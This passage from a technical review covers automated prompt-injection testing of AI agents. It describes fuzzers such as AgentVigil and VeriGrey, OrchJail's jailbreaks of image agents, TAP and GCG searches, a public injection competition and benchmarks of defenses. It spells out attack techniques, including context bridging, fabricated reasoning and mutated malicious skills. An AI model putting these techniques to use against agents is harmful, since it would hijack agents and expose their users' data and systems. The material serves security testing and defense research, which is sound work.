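AgentVigil, first called AgentFuzzer, treats the agent as a black box. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can use the agent like any customer but can plant text only in outside material. After each run, the attacker learns whether the attack worked, for instance by checking whether stolen data arrived in an inbox.

The search starts from templates that the researchers collected from earlier papers, websites and their own experience. These cover several known approaches, such as role-play and imitating the markers that separate parts of the input. Placeholders stand for the model's name, the user's task and the attack goal, so the fuzzer can try one template on many pairs of tasks and goals.

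Testing many pairs is also how AgentVigil gives partial credit. For a template tested on *n* pairs,

score = *s*/*n* + *C* × *k*/*n*

where *s* is the number of pairs on which the attack worked, *k* is how many of those no earlier template had compromised, and *C* is the weight of new coverage. Suppose *C* is 1 and the fuzzer tests two templates on 20 pairs. Template A works on ten pairs, all of which earlier templates had already compromised, and scores 0.50. Template B works on only six, but five of them are new, so it scores 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 and ranks higher. Within a single pair, the result is still success or failure. If the agent opens the attacker's link but never sends the data, the template earns nothing.

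To choose the next seed, AgentVigil adds an exploration bonus to each template's score, much as GPTFuzzer does. It records which template came from which in a tree, but it compares all the templates at once instead of walking down the tree:

score + *c* × √(ln(*V* + 1) / (*v* + *ε*))

Here *v* is the template's visit count, *V* is the total over all templates, *c* sets the size of the bonus, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A template gains a visit whenever the fuzzer creates a descendant of it, but the descendant's results don't change its score. If *ε* is tiny, the bonus for a template with no descendants outweighs everything else, so the fuzzer in effect mutates the best template that hasn't yet served as a seed. Setting *ε* closer to 1 makes the search more likely to return to strong seeds.

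Wang and colleagues mention customized mutators for agents in their introduction to AgentVigil, but the five operators they describe are the same as GPTFuzzer's. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, applies one at random. AgentVigil's agent-specific contributions are in its initial templates, placeholders and scoring.

Wang and colleagues ran the search on AgentDojo and on VWA-adv, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents that take text and images as input. The figures are the percentage of AgentDojo pairs or VWA-adv tasks on which an attack worked.

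| Attack | AgentDojo, agent on o3-mini | VWA-adv, agent on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's handcrafted attacks | 38 | 36 |
| AgentVigil's initial templates | 63 | 54 |
| AgentVigil after fuzzing | 71 | 70 |

On AgentDojo, the initial templates gained 25 of the 33 points before any mutation, and the search added the other eight. On VWA-adv, the search added 16 points and produced 100 new templates instead of 30. The five best templates from the AgentDojo search reached 71 percent together. A pair counted as compromised if any of the five worked, so a single template would do worse. On VWA-adv, the five best reached 60 percent, so the 70 percent in the table probably includes the other templates the search found.

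An ablation on AgentDojo supports the same reading. Coverage stopped rising after about four rounds when the researchers replaced the initial templates with the benchmark's own attacks, and it rose more slowly when they chose seeds at random. Choosing seeds at random removed both the scoring and the selection rule, so that test doesn't show which of them helped.

The next table gives success rates on tasks that the search had not used. The AgentDojo templates came from fuzzing o3-mini and the VWA-adv templates from fuzzing GPT-4o.

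| Agent's model | AgentDojo, handcrafted | AgentDojo, AgentVigil | VWA-adv, handcrafted | VWA-adv, AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% | 65% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% | 29% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% | 44% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% | 51% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | – | 50% | 67% |

The templates transferred well to new tasks on the model they came from. On o3-mini, the attack success rate dropped only from 71 to 65 percent. They did not transfer reliably to other models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the handcrafted attacks did better on both benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues suspect that simpler prompts work better on that model. A tester who changes the model behind an agent therefore needs to run the search again, because old templates may fail on a model that is still vulnerable to new ones.

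The researchers also replayed AgentVigil's templates against defenses that were absent during the search. On o3-mini, repeating the user's request after every tool call cut the templates' success rate from 71 to 12 percent, below the 21 percent that handcrafted attacks achieved against the same defense. With special delimiters marking tool output, AgentVigil's success rate was 49 percent. In a separate demonstration on a local copy of a shopping site, a template planted in a customer review sent a web agent to a web address the researchers chose, during a task of more than ten steps.

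### VeriGrey

AFL looks for inputs that reach new code, but code coverage shows little about what an agent does. Reading a file and overwriting one can run the same agent code and differ only in which tool the model calls. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the sequence of tool calls in place of code coverage.

Recording tool calls requires a thin wrapper around each tool that logs the tool's name and arguments, then runs the tool. In Python, this takes one extra line per tool. An agent's developer can easily add the wrapper, but an outsider attacking a hosted agent usually cannot. Zhang and colleagues designed VeriGrey for developers, and call it greybox because it has access to some of the agent's behavior but not to the inside of the model.

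After a successful run, VeriGrey saves the injection as a finding and doesn't mutate it again. After a failed run, it keeps the injection as a seed if the sequence of tool calls is new. Each seed gets one variant for calling a new tool, one for a new transition between two tools and one for a new sequence overall. GPTFuzzer instead mutates its successes and discards its failures.

Suppose that runs on the supplier email have so far produced only one sequence, in which the agent lists the messages and reads one. Three new variants fail to make the agent forward anything:

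| Variant | Tool calls | What is new | Variants made from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | list, read | Nothing | None; discarded |
| B | list, read, read | Transition and sequence | 2 |
| C | list, read, look up contact | Tool, transition and sequence | 3 |

Variant C receives the most attention, which is right if the lookup is a step toward forwarding. Variant B also becomes a seed, although the agent may only have opened a second email.

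VeriGrey's other new component is a mutation operator called context bridging. The mutator model receives the attack goal, a guess at the user's task, the failed injection and the tool calls that the agent made. It then writes a new injection in which the attack goal appears to be a necessary step of the user's task. The mutator uses the tool calls to decide what to change. If the agent never departed from the user's task, the link between the two tasks needs to be more convincing. If the agent tried to carry out the attack goal and failed, the injection needs clearer directions. Each injection is therefore specific to one user task, unlike AgentVigil's general templates, and an attacker who guesses the task wrongly would probably do worse than the experiments suggest.

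Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. Each search had an average of 8.7 attack goals and could use up to 100 agent runs to achieve them. The success rate is the share of goals that the search achieved at least once, so a goal counts as a success even if the injection works only rarely.

| Agent's model | Baseline, all goals | VeriGrey, all goals | Baseline, hard goals | VeriGrey, hard goals |
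|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 11.3% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 11.9% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 32.0% | 54.6% |

The paper's headline gain of 33 percent is a gain of 33 percentage points on GPT-4.1, where VeriGrey nearly doubled the baseline's rate. The gain was much smaller on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each search, the same model ran the agent and wrote the mutations, so a low rate could reflect either a robust agent or a weak mutator.

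The baseline is also weaker than AgentVigil. AgentVigil's code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a black-box fuzzer inspired by it. Their fuzzer starts from one standard template instead of the collected templates that gave AgentVigil most of its advantage on the same benchmark. It keeps every variant and mutates each once, with no scoring or search tree. VeriGrey therefore beat a simple black-box search, but was not tested against AgentVigil itself.

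The ablation, on GPT-4.1, separates VeriGrey's two main components:

| Version | All goals | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 70.7% | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% |
| Without tool-call feedback | 59.6% | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| Without context bridging | 44.0% | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% |

Context bridging matters more overall, and the feedback matters most for hard goals, where removing it halves the success rate. Zhang and colleagues say this is because hard goals tend to need more steps, and a search that rewards new sequences tends to favor long ones. VeriGrey uses the tool calls both to choose seeds and to inform the mutator, and the version without feedback uses them for neither, so some of the 11 points may come from a better-informed mutator. A tester who can't instrument the tools has to give up the feedback but can still use context bridging, which needs only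 a description of the user's task.

VeriGrey also held up better against defenses. On a subset of 31 user tasks, repeating the user's request after each tool call lowered VeriGrey's success rate only from 69.7 to 65.2 percent, while the baseline's fell from 41.2 to 17.4 percent. The difference probably comes from the bridging, since repeating the request may do little against text that presents the attack as part of that request. The chance to adapt to the defense doesn't explain it, because both searches ran with the defense in place.

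A filter that limited the agent in advance to the tools it needed for the user's task was much more effective, reducing VeriGrey's success rate to 17.4 percent. With no attack, the agent completed 81.7 percent of user tasks with the filter and 85.0 percent without it. A classifier that stopped the agent when it detected an injection held VeriGrey's success rate to 21.6 percent, but the agent completed only 50.4 percent of ordinary tasks.

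### VeriGrey on deployed agents

Zhang and colleagues also tested VeriGrey on two widely used agents. In the first study, a user asks Gemini CLI to fix a real software bug and then run a security scan with an outside tool that the researchers controlled. They wrote ten attack goals, from disclosing data to changing system settings. VeriGrey achieved nine of them and the black-box baseline achieved six. Five of the goals were harder because they required the agent to act outside its project folder. VeriGrey achieved four of these and the baseline achieved one. With the tool filter added, VeriGrey achieved five of the ten goals and the baseline achieved three.

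One of the harder goals illustrates how the feedback works. The agent twice followed the planted instruction but failed to complete it. Each attempt used a different shell command, and a later one succeeded. A log of tool names alone would probably not have shown this progress, because every attempt used the same command-line tool. These results come from one user task, and the agent had advance permission for every action. A user who reviews each command might have stopped some of the attacks.

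The second study tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users extend with downloadable skills. Zhang and colleagues started with 74 skills that security scanners had flagged in its public registry, and chose ten whose malicious behavior would be visible in the agent's trajectory. Only one of the ten unmodified skills worked on each of the three models. With up to 20 agent runs per skill, VeriGrey found working variants of all ten on Kimi K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. The successful variants presented the malicious step as an ordinary part of using the skill.

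Testing an agent only with known malicious skills can be misleading, since resistance to nine of the ten originals was a poor guide to resistance to their variants. However, the experiment doesn't show how much VeriGrey's feedback contributed, because it compares VeriGrey's variants with the unmodified skills and not with another fuzzer's variants.

### Feedback from the browser and from earlier successes

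*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) describes a fuzzer that runs inside the browser alongside the agent it tests. Each page the fuzzer generates contains planted instructions and a trigger, usually a hidden link, and the attack succeeds if the agent clicks the trigger. Scripts on the page also record the agent's reply, its changes to the page and its network requests. The fuzzer gives a written description of the last five attempts to the model that writes the next page.

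These descriptions can distinguish between failures that a success check would score the same. A refusal suggests that the agent recognized the attack. If the agent replies that it can't find the link, it probably accepted the instruction but failed because of a problem with the page.

Whether a click gives no false positives, as Cohen states, depends on the agent. He mentions very simple agents that clicked anything labelled as a button, and for those a click is weak evidence that the planted instructions had any effect. Running the agent on the same page without the instructions would show whether it clicks anyway. The click trigger also misses attacks that change only what the agent tells the user, such as a false statement in a summary.

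The paper offers little evidence of how well the method works. According to its abstract, even the best AI browsers failed in 58 to 74 percent of cases by the tenth round of fuzzing. But the body of the paper describes those figures as an illustrative projection and the test agent as an in-house simulation. The percentages therefore don't measure how often real browsers fail, though the design may still be useful.

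*OrchJail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on agents that make images. The user is the adversary, so the attacks are jailbreaks. A planning model divides the request among several image tools, such as one that draws a scene and others that add or edit objects. Each tool call can look harmless even when the finished picture breaks the rules.

After a successful jailbreak, OrchJail summarizes the tool calls at three levels: the order of the subtasks, how the agent carried out each one, and which tools it chose. A language model then suggests which phrases in the prompt led to each part of this pattern. Chen and colleagues call these explanations causal knowledge. For each new prompt, OrchJail retrieves the three most similar successes and gives their explanations to the mutator, which writes three candidates.

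A judge model scores each candidate on how likely it is to get past the agent's safeguards, how well it preserves the original request, and how likely it is to produce a pattern of tool use that worked before. Only the candidate with the highest total goes to the agent. The third score lets the tester consider the agent's expected behavior before running it.

On three image agents, OrchJail succeeded in 73, 66 and 92 percent of cases, nine or ten points more than JailFuzzer, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. It also needed somewhat fewer queries, 12.2 versus 13.9 on the first agent. However, the paper's definition of success requires the image to match the mutated prompt, not the original request, so a prompt that has lost its harmful content can still count as a success. The judge also scores how well the mutated prompt preserves the request, which reduces this risk but does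 not eliminate it.

In the ablation, removing the guidance lowered the success rate more than removing either the candidate scoring or the seeds written for the agent's tools. Removing the scoring raised the number of queries most. The guidance seems to help the search find working prompts, while the scoring mostly avoids wasted runs. But the ablation doesn't show that the explanations are correct. An explanation that identifies the wrong phrase could still help by pointing the mutator toward wording that had worked before.

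### What each signal costs and where it misleads

| Signal | What the tester needs | How it can mislead the search |
|---|---|---|
| Final success | An oracle | Near misses score the same as complete failures |
| Partial credit across tasks | Many agent runs for each variant | Small samples put templates in the wrong order |
| Tool-call novelty | A log of the agent's tool calls | Harmless detours count as progress |
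| Causal guidance | Earlier successes with their tool calls, and extra model calls | A wrong explanation steers later mutations |

Final success takes the least effort to measure and is the only one of the four signals that shows an attack works. AgentVigil reached 63 percent success before any mutation, which suggests that this signal is enough on its own when the agent is weak or the starting templates are strong. When nearly every attempt fails, it becomes a poor guide, and the other three signals are worth the extra effort.

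Partial credit multiplies the number of agent runs, so on AgentDojo Wang and colleagues tested each new template on only a random quarter of the tasks, at most about 35 pairs. With a sample that small, a template that works half the time would usually score between 33 and 67 percent, so a ten-point difference between two templates is little evidence that one is better. If two templates work on exactly the same pairs, the one tested first gets the whole bonus for new coverage and the second gets none. Easy pairs can dominate the rest of the score, so a template that achieves one difficult goal may rank below another that repeats many easy ones.

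Measuring tool-call novelty adds almost no work to a run once the log exists, but the tester has to decide what counts as new. Zhang and colleagues log each call's name and arguments. If the comparison uses both, a slightly reworded search query makes a new sequence, and nearly every variant becomes a seed. If it uses only names, forwarding an invoice to the accounts department looks identical to forwarding it to an attacker. A tester could instead record the tool's name and one or two details that matter for security, such as whether a recipient is outside the company. It also helps to run the unmodified email several times first and add those sequences to the record, since an agent may make different calls each time it processes the same email. Even then, novelty can't detect an attack that changes only the agent's final answer.

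Causal guidance needs fewer agent runs but more model calls, which is worthwhile when each run is slow. It can't help until the search has found some successful attacks, and it then favors variants that resemble them, so a fuzzer that succeeds early with one kind of attack may neglect the others. Despite its name, the method doesn't establish causation, and Chen and colleagues instruct the model that writes the explanations not to claim true causality. To find out whether a phrase matters, a tester has to delete it and run the agent again.

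## How much the search finds, and how far the numbers can be trusted

The agent fuzzers' success rates come from different agents, goals and budgets, so comparing the rates doesn't show which method is best. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compares two search methods on the same tasks. After each search, it reruns the resulting attack several times to measure how often the attack works.

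### Two search methods on the same tasks

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) works much like the fuzzers already described. An attacker model writes candidate injections, a judge model scores the agent's first response to each from 1 to 10, and the search continues from the best candidates. Here the search began with three candidates, and the attacker model wrote three new versions of each. The search kept at most eight candidates per level and went at most five levels deep.

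GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) needs the model's weights. It leaves the attack goal in plain words, surrounds it with 30 tokens and repeatedly replaces those tokens, using the model's gradients to predict which replacements will help. The final tokens look like noise. Each search took 800 steps and tried 256 replacements per step.

The researchers chose five user tasks and four attack goals from each of AgentDojo's four domains, which gave 80 pairs. They ran four searches per pair with different random seeds and ran each resulting attack six times. In a second version, called universal, they used 18 separate training pairs in each search to look for one wrapper that would work with any attack goal. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack worked.

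| Method | Agent on Qwen3-4B | Agent on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one pair at a time | 23.0% | Under 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Under 1% |
| TAP, one pair at a time | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

TAP clearly outperformed GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours per search against 1.5 for GCG. The GPT-5 results are not a fair comparison, because GCG can't run on a closed model and the researchers could only replay attacks it had found on open ones.

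The gradients seem to have contributed little. When the researchers chose replacement tokens at random, the attack worked in about 33 percent of runs on two of the domains, compared with 25 percent for ordinary GCG. TAP's advantage therefore probably comes from having a language model write the text.

The success rate depends on the attacker model. With GPT-5-mini in place of GPT-5 as the attacker, universal TAP's success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2 to 10.7 percent. Safety training can contribute, since an attacker model may refuse to write injections. Even after the researchers changed the setup to reduce refusals, about 23 percent of GPT-5-mini's outcomes were refusals or empty text. As with VeriGrey's mutator, a low success rate may therefore reflect the attacker model rather than a robust agent.

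Success rates also vary widely between domains, which the averages don't show. On Qwen3-4B, single-pair TAP worked in about 67 percent of runs in the team-messaging domain, where a plain instruction with no search worked in about 25 percent. On GPT-5, universal TAP never worked in the travel domain, which was left out of its training pairs.

### What people found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply. Of all the attempts, 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded.

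Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called ordinary tools (4.8 percent of attempts), followed by agents that operated a graphical interface (3.1 percent) and coding agents (2.5 percent).

The differences between strategies were smaller. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label each attempt with an average of four strategies. Planting fabricated reasoning for the agent to adopt succeeded most often, at 4.3 percent, and emotional appeals least often, at 1.6 percent. Most of the others fell between 3 and 4 percent. Presenting the attack as a necessary step of the user's task, the idea behind VeriGrey's context bridging, succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, about the overall average. These figures pool all the models and settings, but the most successful strategies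 mostly differed from one setting to another. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, so one person's habits could shift a strategy's rate.

Three of the competition's results suggest what an automated search might miss, including concealment. AgentDojo's check doesn't give a higher score to attacks that also leave no sign of themselves in the agent's final reply, so a search scored by that check won't favor them.

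Some human attacks also applied widely. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Universal TAP generalized on Qwen3-4B, but its complete failure in GPT-5's travel domain shows that a search can produce an attack that applies much less widely.

Attacks found on one model may not work on another. The researchers replayed 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Opus. Similarly, GCG attacks found on Qwen3-4B worked less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Searching on a cheap model and replaying the successful attacks on a strong one saves money, but it is likely to miss attacks that a direct search would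 find. Nobody has run TAP or a fuzzer on the competition's scenarios, though, so how much automated search would have missed there is unknown.

### Rates per attempt and rates per target

On GPT-5, Universal TAP worked in 4.7 percent of runs and at least once on 30 percent of the 80 pairs. Each pair had 24 runs (four attacks, six runs each).

If every run had the same 4.7 percent chance of success, about 69 percent of the pairs would have had at least one success. Only about 24 of the 80 pairs (30 percent) did, because the successes were concentrated. The attacks worked in roughly 16 percent of runs on those pairs and never worked on the other 56.

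Single-pair TAP succeeded in 4.5 percent of runs, almost the same rate as the universal attacks, but it compromised only about 14 percent of pairs. On those pairs it worked in roughly 32 percent of runs. The universal attacks would suit a tester who wants to know how many tasks are exposed, while the single-pair attacks would suit one who wants a reliable failure to minimize.

Claude Opus 4.5's results in the competition show the same gap on a larger scale. Only 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts succeeded, yet participants broke 13 (35 percent) of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

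| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% (GPT-5, universal TAP) | Runs in which a finished attack worked | All runs of finished attacks |
| 30% (GPT-5, universal TAP) | Pairs with at least one success in 24 runs | 80 pairs |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, competition) | Submitted attacks that passed | All attempts, including drafts |
| 35% (Claude Opus 4.5, competition) | Scenarios with at least one success | 37 scenarios |

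The 4.7 and 0.5 percent figures come from different tasks and count discarded attempts differently, so they don't show that GPT-5 is weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 or that TAP is better than people. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The rest count as failures, while the candidates TAP discarded aren't counted.

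Rates per target also rise with the number of tries, so they mean little unless that number is given. VeriGrey's 70.7 percent on GPT-4.1, for example, is a rate per goal after up to 100 runs per user task. A useful report gives the number of targets, the number of runs on each, and both rates.

### How much depends on the random seed

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, used Go-Explore, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to test an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there, so it needs a rule for deciding whether two situations are the same. They compared a rule that looked only at the names of the tools the agent had called with one that also looked at arguments, outputs and recent user messages. They ran each rule with five random seeds for 90 seconds and counted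 findings, meaning runs that triggered an automatic security check.

| Seed | Findings, tool names only | Findings, full record |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The eightfold spread that the paper's headline attributes to the seed is the gap between the two rules on seed 42, where the full record produced 16 findings and the other rule produced two. The full record's results ranged from zero to 16 across seeds, which is a stronger reason for doubt. Without seed 42, both rules average exactly 1.75 findings, so a researcher who used only that seed would have reported a large improvement that the other four seeds don't support.

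Bhatt and colleagues suggest that averages settle after three or four seeds, although they caution that they tried only one ordering. In that ordering, seed 42 came first, so the average for the full record started at 16 and drifted down. If it had come last, the average would have been 1.75 after four seeds and jumped to 4.6 with the fifth. When one seed in five produces most of the findings, a sample of three or four can easily leave it out.

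Another experiment gave the search extra points for progress toward an attack. The score included five points for each triggered check and 100 for each verified attack. An attack counted as verified if planted text led directly to a dangerous action that succeeded. Adding only these bonuses raised the number of findings ninefold, from two to 18, but all 18 were false positives, and neither version produced a verified attack. This probably happened because the search never earned the 100-point bonus and accumulated five-point bonuses instead.

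All the reward experiments used seed 42, which is too little evidence for the researchers' conclusion that such rewards are consistently harmful. When they added the bonuses to the full record, findings fell from 16 to one, but the 16 is the same outlier, and one finding is an ordinary result for that rule on the other seeds. The false positives are still a good reason to verify findings before counting them, whatever the seed.

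The number of verified attacks can overstate the variety of attacks found. In a separate test without a filter, the researchers ran up to 100 searches with different seeds. The first 20 searches found four types of attack. Running all 100 raised the number of verified attacks to 54 but added no new type.

When a paper reports only one run per method, readers can't tell whether a higher score came from a better method or a luckier seed. This applies to several of the fuzzer comparisons in the earlier sections, especially where the methods differ by only a few points. Running every method on the same seeds, chosen beforehand, and reporting each result would show whether an advantage holds across seeds. If the budget is fixed, it is usually worth comparing fewer variants to make room for the extra runs.

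### Optimized attacks on defended agents

The newest figures for defended agents also come from single runs. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into tests for prompt injection. The tool produced 183 attacks from AppWorld (a personal assistant), VitaBench (customer service) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). An attacker model had up to 12 rounds to improve each attack. The agent and the attacker both ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash unless stated otherwise.

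In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of attacks that worked. The second is the agent's average score, out of 100, on the same tasks without an attack.

| Defense | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 / 82.5 | 45.9 / 96.0 | 44.4 / 82.2 |
| Sandwiching: repeats the user's task around tool output | 20.8 / 73.6 | 24.7 / 88.8 | 22.2 / 68.9 |
| Spotlighting: marks tool output as data | 25.0 / 80.4 | 20.0 / 92.6 | 37.8 / 77.8 |
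| DataSentinel: detects contaminated tool output | 41.7 / 77.1 | 43.5 / 92.5 | 28.9 / 73.3 |
| PromptArmor: deletes text that a guard model flags | 35.4 / 78.0 | 43.5 / 90.5 | 35.6 / 82.2 |
| MELON: compares the agent's calls with a run that omits the user's task | 35.4 / 65.1 | 25.9 / 88.5 | 26.7 / 66.7 |
| DRIFT: checks calls against a plan made in advance | 22.9 / 70.5 | 18.8 / 83.7 | 8.9 / 68.9 |
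| CaMeL: plans the whole task before reading tool output | 0.0 / 33.7 | – | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Meta-SecAlign: a model trained to resist injections | 2.1 / 22.9 | 11.8 / 13.6 | – |

Every defense lowered the attack success rate, but none combined a very low rate with normal performance on the user's tasks. Small differences between defenses may be due to chance. On AppWorld, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 24 times out of 48, or 50 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 64 percent. Sandwiching and spotlighting differ by only two successful attacks on AppWorld.

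The lowest attack success rates are the least informative. On Terminal-Bench, CaMeL never reached the place where the attack text was, so its zero rate doesn't show that it resisted any attacks. Meta-SecAlign reached that place in at most four of the 48 AppWorld tests, and one of those attacks worked. The attack success rate is 2.1 percent across all 48 tests, but at least 25 percent across the tests where Meta-SecAlign could have encountered the attack. Meta-SecAlign also runs on a different and much weaker model, so the undefended row is the wrong baseline for it.

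Wang and colleagues also tried different agent and attacker models on AppWorld without any defense. As agents, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 resisted more attacks than the default, but attacks still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time against each. As an attacker, GPT-5.6 Luna had a success rate of only 29 percent because it refused to write injections, while three other attackers reached at least 50 percent. GPT-5-mini had the same problem. These refusals are a good reason to try more than one attacker before calling an agent robust.

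### Why winners look stronger than they are

During MetaPI's search, between 71 and 76 percent of the attacks worked at least once. When the researchers ran the attacks from the start of the task on an undefended agent, only 44 to 50 percent worked. Part of the drop occurred because the search replayed the agent's earlier steps up to the injection, whereas in the full run the agent sometimes took another route and never reached the planted text. But on VitaBench this accounts for only two attacks, while at least 25 that had worked during the search failed in the full run.

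The competition shows the same effect. Its judges scored each attack once. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although those against the Claude and GPT models still worked at least half the time.

Some of this loss is selection bias. A search keeps the variants that did best, and a variant can do well because it is strong or because it was lucky. The fewer runs each variant gets, the more its score depends on luck.

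Suppose a search runs 100 variants of the supplier email once each, on an agent whose behavior varies from run to run. Ten strong variants make the agent fail 60 percent of the time, and the other 90, which are weak, make it fail 5 percent of the time.

| | Strong variants | Weak variants |
|---|---|---|
| Variants tried | 10 | 90 |
| Failure rate on a single run | 60% | 5% |
| Expected winners after one run each | 6 | 4.5 |
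| Expected to fail again in at least 3 of 5 fresh runs | 4.1 | 0.005 |

The search ends with about ten winners, each with an observed failure rate of 100 percent from a single run. Their true average failure rate is 36 percent, and nearly half of them are weak. A bigger search can lower that average. With 900 weak variants instead of 90 and the same ten strong ones, it drops to about 11 percent.

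Running each winner five more times removes almost all the weak variants and adds about 50 runs to the original 100. It also removes about a third of the strong variants, though the tester can reduce that loss by allowing more runs. The surviving variants make the agent fail in about 72 percent of those five runs on average, but their true rate is still 60 percent, because the tester has again kept only the variants that did well. An unbiased estimate of the failure rate needs another set of runs that wasn't used to choose the winners. The comparison of TAP and GCG does this by running each attack six times after the search has finished.

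TAP's judge also counts many attacks as successful that the agent never completes, because it gives credit for intent. AgentDojo's check confirmed only 29 percent of the attacks on GPT-5 that the judge marked successful. The same judge would repeat many of these mistakes on fresh runs, so the tester should score those runs with the strictest available oracle.

Confirming winners matters even more before minimization. If the tester minimizes a variant that makes the agent fail only 5 percent of the time, the agent will behave correctly after almost any deletion. The minimizer will then treat every fragment as necessary and return the email almost unchanged.

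## Shrinking a failing prompt with delta debugging

Once fresh runs have confirmed that a variant makes the agent fail reliably, the tester can delete text from it with ddmin, the minimizing form of delta debugging. We assume for now that the agent gives the same verdict every time it reads the same email, although many agents don't.

### The algorithm

At every point, ddmin holds a current input, on which the agent fails, and a number of blocks, *n*, which starts at 2.

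1. Split the current input into *n* blocks of roughly equal size.
2. Test each block on its own. If the agent fails on one, that block becomes the current input. Set *n* to 2 and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, test each complement, meaning everything except one block. If the agent fails on one, that complement becomes the current input. Reduce *n* by one, but not below 2, and return to step 1.
4. If the agent failed on none of these and some blocks still hold more than one fragment, double *n*, up to the number of fragments, and return to step 1.
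5. If every block is a single fragment, stop.

In the supplier email, ddmin can delete only the planted fragments, F1 to F8. The user's request and the supplier's ordinary text stay in place, so testing a block means giving the agent the ordinary email plus only that block's fragments.

Reducing *n* by one in step 3 keeps the remaining blocks the same size. The minimizer has already tested those blocks, so if it caches results it doesn't need to run the agent on them again. Zeller notes that going back to two blocks would mean working down through all the larger sizes a second time.

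Zeller calls a test unresolved when it gives no usable verdict, for example because a deletion damaged the email so badly that the mail tool can't open it and the agent never reads the text. ddmin treats an unresolved test like a pass and puts the deleted text back. Recording the two separately is still useful, because only a pass is evidence about the agent.

### The supplier email, step by step

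The agent forwards a message only if F3 and F6 are both present. The table omits tests with cached results.

| Current input | Blocks | Agent behaves correctly on | Agent fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1–F8 | 2 | F1–F4; F5–F8 | – |
| F1–F8 | 4 | F1–F2; F3–F4; F5–F6; F7–F8 | F3–F8 |
| F3–F8 | 3 | {F3, F4, F7, F8} | F3–F6 |
| F3–F6 | 2 | Nothing new to test | – |
| F3–F6 | 4 | F3; F4; F5; F6; F4–F6 | {F3, F5, F6} |
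| {F3, F5, F6} | 3 | Nothing new to test | {F3, F6} |
| {F3, F6} | 2 | Nothing new to test | – |

Neither half of the email works alone, because F3 is in the first half and F6 is in the second. When ddmin splits the email into four blocks, it can drop F1 and F2 together, and then F7 and F8. When it moves to single fragments, it drops F4 and then F5. It stops at {F3, F6} because it has already tested F3 and F6 separately. The reduction takes 16 distinct tests after the initial run on the full email.

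Ten of those 16 tests kept only one block, and none of the ten shortened the email. The Fuzzing Book's version of ddmin tests only complements, which would reduce the total here to 12.

Deleting one fragment at a time takes even fewer tests. The tester removes each fragment in turn, starting with F1, and puts it back if the agent stops failing. One pass takes eight tests and leaves F3 and F6. Two more tests confirm that neither fragment causes the failure alone, for a total of ten.

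### When ddmin saves tests

ddmin's advantage appears when the input is long and few of its parts matter, because one successful test can then remove hundreds of fragments. Suppose an input has two necessary fragments, one in each half. Each time ddmin halves the block size, it needs about seven new tests: four for the blocks and, on average, three for the complements. Doubling the length of the input therefore adds about seven tests to ddmin's total, while it doubles the work of deleting fragments one at a time.

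| Fragments | ddmin, average | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 10 |
| 64 | 37 | 66 |
| 1,024 | 65 | 1,026 |

The two methods need about the same number of tests at roughly 30 fragments. Deleting sentences one by one is therefore reasonable for a ten-sentence injection, but ddmin is better for a long web page. If most fragments are necessary, ddmin wastes tests on large deletions that never work. With eight fragments that are all necessary, it runs 26 tests to find that nothing can be removed, while one-at-a-time deletion needs eight tests.

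Zeller gives the limits for an input of *n* fragments. In the best case, one fragment causes the failure and every input that contains it fails. ddmin is then a binary search and takes at most 2 log₂ *n* tests. The worst case takes *n*² + 3*n*. It has two phases:

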